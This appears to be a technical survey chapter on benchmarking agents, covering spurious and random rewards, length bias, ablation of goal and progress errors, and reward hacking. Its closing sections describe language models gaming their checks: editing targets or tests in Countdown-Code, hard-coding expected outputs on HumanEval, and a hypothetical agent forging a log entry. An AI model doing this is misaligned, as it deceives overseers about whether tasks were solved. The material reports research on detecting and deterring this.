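Suppose that in every recorded run of the corridor, the agent walks straight to one key or the other. The recording stops when the agent reaches the blue key, but continues while it stands at the red key. Every recorded reward is set to zero, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to every step beyond the recordings. The steps after the blue key then have a total discounted reward of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so from cell 5 the walk to the blue key has an estimated return of 0.9^5 × (−10), or −5.9. The walk to the red key has a return of 0, so the agent fetches the red key.

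Negating the true reward doesn't change this, because reaching the red key now scores −0.656, still much better than −5.9. An agent that only copied the recordings would walk to the blue key as often as the recorded agents did. If whoever made the recordings had stopped them at the red key and let them continue at the blue one, the pessimistic agent would fetch the blue key instead. If some recordings had shown an agent pacing in the middle, pacing would be as safe as standing at the red key, and a zero reward would give no reason to prefer either.

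Many real datasets have this kind of *length bias*. In the hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward quickly, and the episode ends if it falls, so longer recordings tend to be better. Here are some results for ATAC, one of the most reliably pessimistic algorithms in the study. Scores are scaled linearly so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Dataset | Copying the data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
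|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality runs | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random runs | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, mixed runs | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Two-legged walker, medium-quality runs | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-quality runs | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |

On the medium-quality hopper data, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards did better than agents trained with the true one. The mixed hopper data came from several policies and contained more ways to stay upright, some slow, so the true reward made a large difference. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias. There, the agents with wrong rewards did about as well as agents that copied the data.

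The column with falls deleted is the fairer comparison for the hopper and walker. Li and colleagues edited the wrong-reward datasets to remove the steps in which the robot fell, because a pessimistic agent might otherwise treat falling as safe because it appears in the data. This deletion gives the agent information about the task that isn't in the reward. On the random hopper data, deleting falls raised the true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of the apparent advantage of a zero reward.

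The deletion can also make wrong rewards look worse than they are. Another algorithm, CQL, scored 81.4 on the walker data with the true reward and 2.0 with a zero reward. With the true reward but the falls deleted, it scored 2.1. So deleting the falls was enough to cause the collapse, even when the reward was correct.

The agents also had some indirect help from the true reward. For most of the algorithms, the researchers tried up to four settings for each combination of dataset and reward type, and kept the one with the best true score. Someone without the true reward couldn't choose settings that way. The final scores came from ten new training runs with each chosen setting, so luck in the tuning runs is unlikely to explain the main pattern.

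A second set of experiments used 15 Meta-World tasks. For each task, the researchers recorded 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs with random noise added to it. ATAC and a similar algorithm, trained on wrong rewards, generally succeeded about as often as agents that copied the data, or more often. But Li and colleagues had changed the environment so that an episode ended with a special signal on success, which provided information about the goal that the wrong rewards didn't. They note that the original version, where every run lasts 500 steps, generally wouldn't have the helpful bias.

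### Measuring the bias in a dataset

The gap formula gives a share with no useful meaning when the floor is above the ceiling, as it is on the medium-quality hopper data. There, the ceiling with falls deleted is 88.1 and the zero-reward floor is 94.0. An agent that scored only 60 would have a share of (60 − 94.0)/(88.1 − 94.0), or about 5.8, which would make a poor agent look extraordinary.

Li and colleagues propose using the wrong-reward runs to measure the dataset instead:

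estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negative), 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible true return, and the other three terms are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. The formula uses the lowest of those three returns. If even that return is close to J*, the denominator is small and the estimated bias is large.

With J* set to 100, the scores in the table give an estimate of 100/8.5, or about 12, for the medium-quality hopper data, 1.9 for the mixed hopper data, and 1.7 for the half-cheetah data. The estimate becomes infinite if the worst agent reaches J*, as happened with ATAC on expert recordings of the hopper and the walker.

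A low estimate doesn't prove that the reward mattered. On the random hopper data, the formula gives about 1.2, close to its minimum of 1 for non-negative scores, yet the wrong rewards did about as well as the true one with falls deleted. All the agents there scored far below J*. The estimate also depends on the algorithm, since a less pessimistic one may fail to use a bias that is present.

When an offline method looks successful, a useful check is to train it on wrong rewards as well as the true one. If the scores are similar, the benchmark can't show that the method uses its reward well. The same effect can work against a designer when the recordings favour unwanted behaviour, because even a correct reward may not be enough to change it. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset could persist this way after somebody relabels it with a different reward.

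A zero reward can also be a deliberate choice for data that nobody has scored. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method gives every unlabelled step the minimum reward, which is zero when rewards can't be negative. The labelled steps keep their true rewards, so this isn't a zero-reward baseline.

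Giving unlabelled steps a reward of 0 can work. Suppose a dataset has 100 recorded steps onto the red key, and somebody has labelled 20 of them with a reward of 1. The other 80 get 0, so the average reward for reaching the key is 0.2. That is too low, but it is still the only positive reward in the corridor, so the best policy doesn't change. Missing labels can do harm if they are spread unevenly. If the blue key had a true reward of 0.5 and somebody had labelled every step onto it, its average would stay at 0.5 and the agent would learn to go to the wrong key.

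### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A similar surprise came from language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct reward with weaker or meaningless ones. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, their main test.

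One replacement rewarded agreement with the model's own most common answer, which is often right. Another used only questions where that answer was wrong, and rewarded it anyway. A third rewarded any answer inside the box that the instructions asked for, and a fourth ignored the answer and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The table shows the gains, with their share of the gap calculated from two floors.

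| Reward | Gain in percentage points | Share, with the original model as floor | Share, with random reward as floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Chosen wrong answer | 24.1 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Random | 21.4 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Boxed answer | 13.8 | 0.47 | −0.99 |

The boxed-answer reward recovered almost half of the gap when compared with the original model, but it did worse than random rewards. A zero-reward baseline would not have revealed this. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so a constant reward leaves the model unchanged. A random reward given only one time in a thousand did eventually raise the score.

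The effect depended heavily on the model. It appeared in other Qwen2.5 models, though random rewards helped the smaller ones less. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

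Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in what they call *code reasoning*, where the model writes Python code while solving a problem and predicts the output because it can't run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more.

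Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points to 64.4% without any training, a larger gain than the boxed-answer reward achieved. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Using code can't fully explain the gains from these rewards, though. When answers containing Python earned no reward, the boxed-answer reward stopped helping, but the chosen-wrong-answer reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500.

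On average, a random reward should raise an answer's probability as often as it lowers it, so it isn't obvious how it could strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues pointed to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, a word's probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, while a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. They argued that this asymmetry favours what the model already tends to do. When they prevented clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, although some runs still improved by chance.

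A later paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), disputes this account and argues that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was 0%. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in any model's training data. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly damaged the model.

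This is strong evidence that the model had memorised part of MATH-500. The arithmetic test is less conclusive about what caused the gains, because long calculations differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format lowered the original model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to what it could do without that format, so the floor had been set too low.

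In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They find that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal of its own and instead makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't necessarily make them better. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and say that memorisation of the test by Qwen models can't explain those gains. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found instead that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorisation to particular layers inside the model.

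Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but the random reward contained no information about which answers were correct, so any gain had to come from the model's earlier training, the learning algorithm or the way the test was run. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* says that such gains don't reflect a real improvement in ability, and recommends spurious rewards as a routine control. In an online critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

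### A checklist for comparing agents

1. **Give every agent the same budget.** This includes training steps, demonstrations and attempts at tuning. If the method gets twenty settings and the oracle gets one, the ceiling will be too low.

2. **Repeat the training with several random seeds, and use the same number for each agent.** A seed fixes the random choices in a run. Zakharov and Whiteson used three seeds, Xie and colleagues five, and Li and colleagues ten.

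3. **Test the agents on the same situations and compare them in pairs.** Suppose one agent succeeds in 70 of 100 layouts and another in 62. If the layouts were different for each agent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time between equally good agents. If the layouts were the same and the agents' results differed on only 12 of them, with the first agent winning 10, the figure falls to about 4%. This compares two trained agents, so it still has to be repeated across seeds before it says much about the two methods.

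4. **Use at least two floors.** One should remove the information in the reward, and another should remove the instruction. For a model with earlier training, a random reward is more revealing than a zero reward, and the original model with a good prompt should be a third floor.

5. **Name the ceiling exactly.** "Oracle" isn't enough. "The same algorithm, trained for a million steps on Meta-World's hand-written reward" tells the reader what changed and why another agent might beat it.

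6. **Report the raw scores beside the share of the gap.** Recalculate the share for each seed to see how much it varies, and leave it out if the ceiling isn't clearly above the floor.

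## Finding out which error caused a failure

The gap between an agent and a single ceiling shows how much performance is missing, but not which part to repair. Suppose an agent in the corridor succeeds in 40% of tests, but in all of them when given the true reward. The missing 60 points could come from misread requests, bad progress estimates or both. To find out, the designer can replace one part at a time with a correct version and run the agent again.

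### Replacing one part at a time

The full test has four runs, one for each combination of goal (the interpreter's or the true one) and progress estimate (the estimator's or the true distance). The planner, training budget and test layouts stay the same.

Suppose the interpreter picks the right key for 80% of requests. The estimator is so poor that the agent reaches whichever key it is after in only half of its runs before time runs out. If the two errors are independent, the success rates are:

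| | Estimated progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred goal | 40% | 80% |
| True goal | 50% | 100% |

The true goal by itself adds 10 points and true progress by itself adds 40, but the two together add 60 instead of 50. In 10% of the runs (20% × 50%) both parts fail, and correcting only one of them doesn't save those runs. The extra 10 points are the *interaction*:

interaction = both true − true goal only − true progress only + neither = 100 − 50 − 80 + 40 = 10

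Because of the interaction, the number of points attributed to each error depends on which is corrected first. A designer who corrects the goal first will attribute 10 points to the goal and 50 to progress. One who corrects progress first will attribute 20 to the goal and 40 to progress. Averaging the two orders gives 15 and 45, which also adds up to 60. But a designer who can make only one repair should compare the 10 points gained by correcting the goal alone with the 40 gained by correcting progress alone.

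Errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose an agent is told to fetch the red key, but its interpreter always mistakes red for blue, and its estimator is backwards, so the score rises as the agent moves away from its goal. The agent then walks away from the blue key and fetches the red one. Correcting only one error sends the agent to the blue key every time, so each repair looks harmful when tested alone.

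"True progress" has to mean the distance to the goal the agent is pursuing, even if that goal is wrong. If an agent has misread "red" as "blue" and the designer gives it the distance to the red key, that also corrects its goal, so the misreading will look like a progress error.

The interaction is also harder to measure than the separate effects, because it combines the noise in all four results. With 100 separate tests for each result in the table, the interaction's standard error is about 8 points, so an interaction of 10 points could easily be chance. Using the same layouts for all four runs usually reduces this error.

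A true measure of progress is hard to get outside a simulator, so replacing only the goal is easier. *ProgressCompass* replaced part of the progress estimate but trained no agents.

### A sentence, a picture and several floors

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SLIM that gives each scene both a goal sentence and a goal picture. The scene is a flat, simulated arena with a small round pusher, up to three objects and two coloured zones. On the easy tier, the pusher only has to reach the right zone. On the medium tier, it has to push an object into the zone, with the pusher, object and zone starting in a straight line. On the hard tier, they start slightly out of line, so the pusher has to steer. On the very hard tier, they start far apart.

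Like LAGO, the agent plans with a world model, searching for actions whose predicted latent states are on average close to a goal state. The goal state comes from either the goal picture or a small network that takes the sentence and the current picture as input. The world model, distance measure and planner stay the same, so switching from the sentence to the picture changes only the goal state.

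| What the agent received | Easy | Medium | Hard | All four tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal picture | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.368 |
| Sentence | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.235 |
| Sentence with a colour absent from the scene | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| Sentence replaced by zeros | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Nothing (goal-agnostic policy) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Every agent in the table scored zero on the very hard tier. The sentence row gives the average score of three trained versions of the sentence-reading network. The next two rows come from one of those versions, which scored 0.245 when given normal sentences.

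By the gap formula, the sentence recovers 64% of the picture's advantage when the floor is the zeroed sentence, (0.235 − 0.003)/(0.368 − 0.003), and 54% when the floor is the goal-agnostic policy, (0.235 − 0.08)/(0.368 − 0.08).

Neither floor is quite neutral. The network was trained on real sentences, so a string of zeros can produce an arbitrary goal state and send the planner to the wrong place. This is closer to giving the planner a wrong goal than to giving it no information. The goal-agnostic policy moves in one direction for a fixed number of steps and then stops. Strohm and colleagues chose the best direction and duration for each tier after seeing the results, which makes the floor a little too high. But the policy also can't plan, which makes the floor too low for a test of what the sentence contributes.

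A wrong colour did worse than ignoring the goal, because it usually led the planner away from places where a blind policy would sometimes have succeeded by luck. It did better than zeros, perhaps because the rest of the sentence still described the kind of task, and the network sometimes chose the right zone anyway. So the wrong-colour score measures the harm from a misleading word and isn't a baseline for having no goal.

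A better floor would be an agent that plans as well as the others but picks one of the two zones at random. Strohm and colleagues didn't run one, but if it reached its chosen zone as reliably as the agent with the picture, it would succeed on half of the easy scenes, for an overall success rate of 0.125, not counting lucky pushes. Measured from that floor, the sentence recovers about 45% of the gap.

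The share also varies widely between tiers, which the overall figure doesn't show. Measured from the goal-agnostic policy, giving the agent the sentence recovers 82% of the gap on the easy tier and 24% on the hard tier. On the medium tier the share is −1.4, because the agent with the sentence did worse than the goal-agnostic policy.

The researchers also tested whether the sentence-reading network itself caused the failure, by training a similar network that received the goal picture instead of the sentence. It scored 0.363, almost the same as using the picture directly, while a network of the same simple design that received sentences scored 0.195. Using a trained network to produce the goal state therefore barely lowered the score, and the loss came from deriving that state from words. This is difficult partly because "The red object is at the green zone" fits many arrangements of the scene,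 while the picture shows exactly one, including where the pusher should end up.

With the same planner and distance, success fell from 0.368 to 0.235 when the goal came from a sentence. So far, this supports the claim that misreading the goal caused the drop.

### The right zone but no push

The next test makes that conclusion less secure. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent was reading the colour or had just learned where targets usually are. On the easy tier, they swapped the two zones, so that the wrong colour was in the target's usual place. In all 300 episodes the agent ended closer to the zone in the sentence, and it never stopped at the decoy. It succeeded in 252 of them, against 253 without the swap. (There were only 50 different scenes, each run with three networks and two planning horizons.)

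The agent was therefore very good at identifying the right zone. The decoy test didn't involve pushing, so it can't rule out that the agent was confused about which *object* to push. But failure on the pushing tiers seems to have had another main cause.

Strohm and colleagues then split the goal into three stages, giving the agent a new sentence every seven planning steps. The first sentence was "Position the pusher behind the red object, aligned with the green zone". The second told it to push the object halfway, and the third was the original goal sentence. The stages changed the route but not the object or the zone. Success on the medium and hard tiers rose from 0.04 to 0.25. Extra time didn't have the same effect, since the single sentence with 30 steps instead of 20 still reached only 0.04 on the medium tier and 0.05 on the hard one.

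The researchers also supplied pictures of the same stages, which gives something close to the four-way test. These are averages for the medium and hard tiers, all from one round of evaluation:

| | Final goal only | Goal in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Pictures | 0.215 | 0.585 |

Replacing the sentence with a picture raises the success rate by 0.175, and adding stages to the sentence raises it by 0.21. Doing both raises it by 0.545, which is 0.16 more than the sum of the separate gains. Adding stages nearly tripled the success rate of an agent that already had a perfect picture of the goal, so something other than misreading the goal was causing that agent to fail.

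The stages do more than correct the progress estimate, though. They give the planner nearer targets, which also reduces the effect of errors in the world model's predictions, because those errors grow with each predicted step. They also make the goal state more accurate. When the network computed the goal state for the final sentence from the starting picture, the result was 2.3 to 3.5 times as far from the correct one as when it used the halfway picture. The agent given one sentence had a goal state with the right zone but only a rough version of the finished scene.

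Accurate knowledge of progress didn't help when the rule for using it was too strict. When the simulator checked that each stage was complete before the agent moved on, overall success was 0.215, compared with 0.340 for the same network with the fixed schedule. In 91% of medium episodes and 80% of hard ones, the simulator never registered the push as halfway done, so the agent never received the final sentence. A looser rule, which let the agent move on when it was close to the current target or had stopped getting closer, did about as well as the fixed schedule.

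Misreading became the main problem again when the sentences used nouns the network had never seen in training. Staged sentences then scored only 0.09 on the medium tier and 0.06 on the hard tier, so most of the benefit of the stages disappeared.

An earlier stage of the same project provides the clearest evidence that a correct goal isn't enough. The original world model succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, even though it had the correct goal picture every time. A scripted controller with access to the simulator solved every scene on the first three tiers, so those tasks were possible. The model failed because its latent state had almost no information about where anything was. A separate network trained to predict the pusher's position from the latent state was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same as guessing the middle of the range every time. The computed distance to the goal was therefore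 nearly the same whatever the agent did.

The repair added a training objective in which a small network had to predict the action taken between two successive latent states. This forced the world model to record the effects of actions. On the easy tier, the rank correlation between the planner's score for a sequence of actions and the result in the simulator rose from about zero to 0.84. Overall success rose to an average of 0.348 over three training runs, the best of which is the 0.368 run in the first table.

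Success rose about a hundredfold after the repair, although the goal was correct both before and after it. The repair improved the model's predictions as well as its distances, so progress errors can't fully explain the original failure. Still, neither the goal nor the distance is of any use when the other fails completely. The broken distance with a perfect goal scored 0.003, as did the repaired distance with a zeroed sentence.

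### Better goals or better descriptions of the scene

Shen and colleagues tried a similar substitution on text-based agents. Their system, StateFactory, is well suited to this kind of test because its parts are separate.

At each step, a language model reads the latest observation and updates a list of objects and their attributes, such as "mug: location, on the table; temperature, hot". It also turns the instruction into a goal list, which gives the attributes the objects should have when the task is finished. The prompt strictly separates goals from plans. If the task is to put a hot mug in a cabinet, "the mug is hot" and "the mug is in the cabinet" belong on the goal list, but "the cabinet is open" doesn't, even if the agent has to open it first. GPT-4o confused the two when it treated an open freezer as part of the goal. The goal list can change during the task, but mostly to become more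 specific, for example when the agent finds a particular mug.

The reward compares the two lists:

reward = average over goal objects of max [identity similarity × attribute similarity]

where the maximum is over all objects in the current scene. Suppose the similarity of two attributes is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A hot mug on the table then has one of its two attributes right, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A hot plate in the cabinet has both attributes right but is the wrong object. If the text model rates "mug" and "plate" as 0.4 similar, the plate scores 0.4 and the mug is still the best match. If it rates them as 0.6 similar, the plate wins, and the agent gets more credit for the wrong object than for the right one. The goal list was correct in both cases.

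To test the system, the researchers collected 2,454 runs from five text environments, including household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. Half were successful runs with some random steps added, and the other half came from an agent that acted at random. They scored the rewards by their EPIC distance from the true rewards, where lower is better.

With StateFactory's own goal list, the error was 0.30. When the researchers replaced that list with the true final state of a successful run, the error fell only to 0.28. Changing the description of the current scene mattered much more:

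| Description of the scene | Error |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 0.57 |
| Relevant facts as separate sentences | 0.43 |
| Facts grouped by object | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 |

Better descriptions lowered the error by 0.27, and using the true goal lowered it by another 0.02. The correlation with the true reward rose from roughly 0.35 to roughly 0.82 with better descriptions, then to roughly 0.84 with the true goal. Switching to the weakest text-comparison model in the study raised the error to 0.45, so the choice of that model also mattered more than the remaining errors in the goal.

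This evidence against the claim is weaker than it looks, because the goal went from good to perfect while the descriptions went from raw text to good. A fairer test would also have started with a crude reading of the goal, or ended with a perfect description of the scene. The instructions were also fairly explicit, so they were hard to misread. And the two parts aren't fully separate. The language model uses the goal to decide which objects are relevant enough to list, so a badly misread goal could make the description worse too.

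The rewards helped agents complete more tasks. Shen and colleagues started with ReAct, an agent in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and used StateFactory to rank its candidate actions. The success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household tasks in AlfWorld, from 85% to 93% on stacking blocks, and from 23% to 35% on science experiments. Some of the gain may come from considering several actions at each step, which plain ReAct doesn't do. The researchers don't report a planning run with the true goal state, so it isn't clear how many more tasks the agent would have completed without the last 0.02 of reward error.

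### Inferring what the user left out

The result can be very different when the instruction is incomplete. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; final version at EMNLP 2026) tested whether agents can work out a person's habits from earlier behaviour. The agent sees three recordings of household tasks and then gets a vague instruction in a new scene. In one example, the person in the recordings always puts fruit on the bed and pens on the table. When the new scene had a grape, a banana and a pencil, the small model Llama 3 8B put all three on the bed.

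The researchers had each model plan in three ways: directly from the recordings, from the person's preference as the model had first stated it in words, and from the true preference. The score is the number of actions one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the reference plan, so lower is better. The reference plans average about 16 actions for preferences about where things go and 36 for preferences about the order of tasks.

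| Model | Placement: direct | Placement: stated first | Placement: true preference | Order: direct | Order: stated first | Order: true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.94 | 12.46 | 3.28 | 34.76 | 30.02 | 18.92 |
| EILEV | 12.88 | 12.89 | 11.18 | 33.10 | 33.03 | 26.57 |

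GPT-5.5 received the recordings as text, and the other three received video.

For placement, GPT-5.5 planned almost perfectly once it had the true preference. Replacing the model's own statement of the preference with the true one removed 94% of the error. This is the strongest evidence for the claim in any of these experiments, because the planner stayed the same and nearly all the error came from not knowing what the person wanted.

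For order, the same substitution removed only 22% of the error. With the true preference, GPT-5.5's plans still needed nearly ten changes, which misreading the preference can't explain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the failure is mostly in acquiring the preference, and their placement results support this well. Their order results support it only if direct planning is the baseline, in which case the error fell from 21.92 to 9.77.

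Comparing against direct planning exaggerates the benefit of stating the preference, because the direct-planning prompt didn't mention preferences. When the researchers told Gemini to infer the preference silently and output only the plan, its placement error fell from 8.72 to 4.56, close to the 4.28 it reached by stating the preference. So a good part of the original error came from not trying to infer the preference, rather than from inferring it incorrectly.

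A weak planner can hide a misread goal, as happened with EILEV, a small model for first-person video. EILEV named the right placement preference only 38% of the time, yet giving it the true preference lowered its placement error only from 12.89 to 11.18, because it planned too poorly to benefit. A designer who tested only EILEV might wrongly conclude that inferring preferences hardly matters. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that almost never reached any key would benefit little from being given the correct goal.

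GPT-5.5 named the right placement preference in 92.5% of cases. If the true preference helped only in the other 7.5%, each misreading would have to account for about 30 changes, in plans that should have about 16 actions. So the true preference probably also helped when the model had already inferred the right one, perhaps because its wording was clearer. If so, substituting the true preference overstates the harm from misreading.

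The models also had an easier task than a real household robot would, because the prompt listed all the possible preferences and they only had to choose one. Even so, without the recordings, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 82% for placement and from 78% to 19% for order. A robot can often use common sense to guess where the eggs go, but not whether a particular person cleans before or after cooking.

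### The same test with two robots

A goal can also come from a wordless demonstration, and the substitution works the same way. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, trained agents that practise alone, without rewards or examples. Each agent picks its own goals, favouring situations it has rarely visited, and learns to reach them. Later it sees one expert demonstration, infers the expert's goal and tries to reach it.

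The method assumes that experts favour actions that earn more reward but don't always choose the best one. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | demonstration) ∝ P(goal) × exp(reward the demonstration earns under that goal) / Z

where Z is larger for goals on which ordinary behaviour would also earn a lot. Dividing by Z takes account of how hard each goal is. A demonstration that does moderately well at something difficult is better evidence of intention than one that does well at something anybody would achieve by accident.

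Without that correction, a method can infer the wrong goal even from perfect data. Suppose a robot's goal is to leave a room, but the door opens on only half of the robot's attempts. With γ = 0.5, the robot spends two thirds of its discounted time inside the room. A method that treats the most visited place as the goal will infer that the robot's goal was to stay. Wantlin and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that an earlier method, based on forward-backward representations, can infer the wrong policy.

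The researchers then replaced the inferred goal with the true one for two simulated robots: Pusher, an arm that has to push an object to a target, and Ant, a four-legged robot that has to walk to one. They measured the agent's return as a share of the expert's. For Pusher, using the true goal closed most of the gap with the expert, so the agent could do the task but had often misunderstood the demonstration. For Ant, most of the gap remained. They think this is probably because the goals Ant chose for practice differed from the goals in the test.

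The remaining gap for Ant isn't clearly a progress error. The agent had the right goal but hadn't practised enough on goals like it, which is a weakness in the policy. The four-way test would need a third part, and so eight runs instead of four, to separate this weakness from a bad estimate of progress.

Wantlin and colleagues tested the practice goals separately, by comparing agents that chose their own goals with agents that practised on goals from the test's distribution. In simulated mazes, agents that chose their own goals kept performing well as the mazes grew, while those given the supposedly ideal test goals did not. Choosing unfamiliar places as goals probably made the first group explore more. Replacing part of an agent with its "true" version can therefore make the agent worse, which would make the original part look better than it is.

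The study used one random seed for each type of policy, so the contrast between Pusher and Ant might not hold if the study were repeated with more seeds. If it does, a better method for inferring goals would help Pusher much more than Ant, although both robots run the same algorithm.

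## Words and scores in the training of language models

When a language model is trained, the prompt usually states the task in words, and a program or another model scores the answer. Most of the systems in earlier sections derived the reward from the sentence that stated the task, so an error in φ changed what the agent pursued. But a language model can interpret the prompt correctly and still be rewarded for something other than what the prompt requests.

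Suppose somebody asks the corridor agent for the red key, but the agent receives a reward of 1 as soon as a logbook contains an entry for that key. A clerk makes the entry when the agent reaches cell 10, but the agent can also write in the logbook. Walking to the key gives a return of 0.656, and forging the entry on the first step gives 1. The best policy for the specified reward is therefore to forge the entry and never move, which gives an intended return of 0. Correcting φ wouldn't help, because the reward doesn't depend on it. The agent may need to understand the request to know which entry to forge.

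### Tests, checked answers and scored steps

The verifiable rewards used in the mathematics experiments also suit programming tasks, where a program runs the model's code on a set of tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of such rewards. Somebody has to know the answer or write the tests, and the reward often comes only at the end, so it doesn't show which step of a long argument went wrong.

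A trained reward model can score each step instead, which makes it a kind of progress estimator. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found that rewards for whole answers can work better than step scores in reinforcement learning, and that step scores may lead to severe reward hacking because they are noisier. Even accurate step scores can make a wrong answer earn more than a right one. If a model gets 0.1 for every correct step and 1 for the right answer, a correct five-step solution earns 1.5, but twenty true but pointless steps followed by a wrong answer earn 2. As in the corridor example, where the problem was pacing, the goal is right but the reward for progress is bad.

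### A test that the model can edit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task with one reward for training the model and another that only the researchers see. The model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each exactly once. For example, it can reach 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. The puzzle and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both.

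The *proxy reward* is 1 if the test passes, and the *true reward* is 1 if the model's expression solves the original puzzle. A model can get the proxy reward without the true reward by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers count both as reward hacking.

Eight models were first trained directly on the proxy reward, and only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was open throughout.

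Khalifa and colleagues then added *supervised fine-tuning*, a common preliminary stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were cheats. Models trained on these examples almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat on 80 to 90% of puzzles. In the final evaluation, they cheated on over 96%.

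About 1% was enough for those two models but not for others. After the same training, Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. The proportion of cheats may matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after seeing about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000, although the amount of fine-tuning also differed.

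The models that cheated do not seem to have misunderstood the puzzle. The best evidence is a run in which the researchers deleted the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. The model almost never cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78. The request hadn't changed, so it must have been clear enough. Some of the contaminated models also abandoned correct solutions as they learned to cheat. The main fault was in the measurement, because a model could change the test's result without solving the puzzle.

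Telling the model in the prompt not to modify the tests kept cheating below 20%, but the strict version of the instruction reduced the true reward to zero and the milder one left it at about 0.4. Penalizing cheating in the reward worked better. With a penalty p, a cheat received a reward of 1 − p instead of 1. If a model can solve a puzzle honestly with probability q, cheating has the higher expected reward only when q is below 1 − p. So honesty is the better strategy above a 75% chance of solving the puzzle when p = 0.25, and above 25% when p = 0.75. In the experiment, larger penalties did suppress cheating faster, and the true reward kept improving. Applying the penalty doesn't require access to the solution, because a program can detect cheating by checking whether the model has altered the files.

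The models also cheated more on other tasks after this training. Khalifa and colleagues gave them problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. Of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% were cheats before any of this training and 38% were after it. On these problems, the models typically copied expected results into their code instead of rewriting the test. A second language model identified the cheats, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. The percentage could also rise if fewer honest solutions passed, so it doesn't measure only the tendency to cheat.

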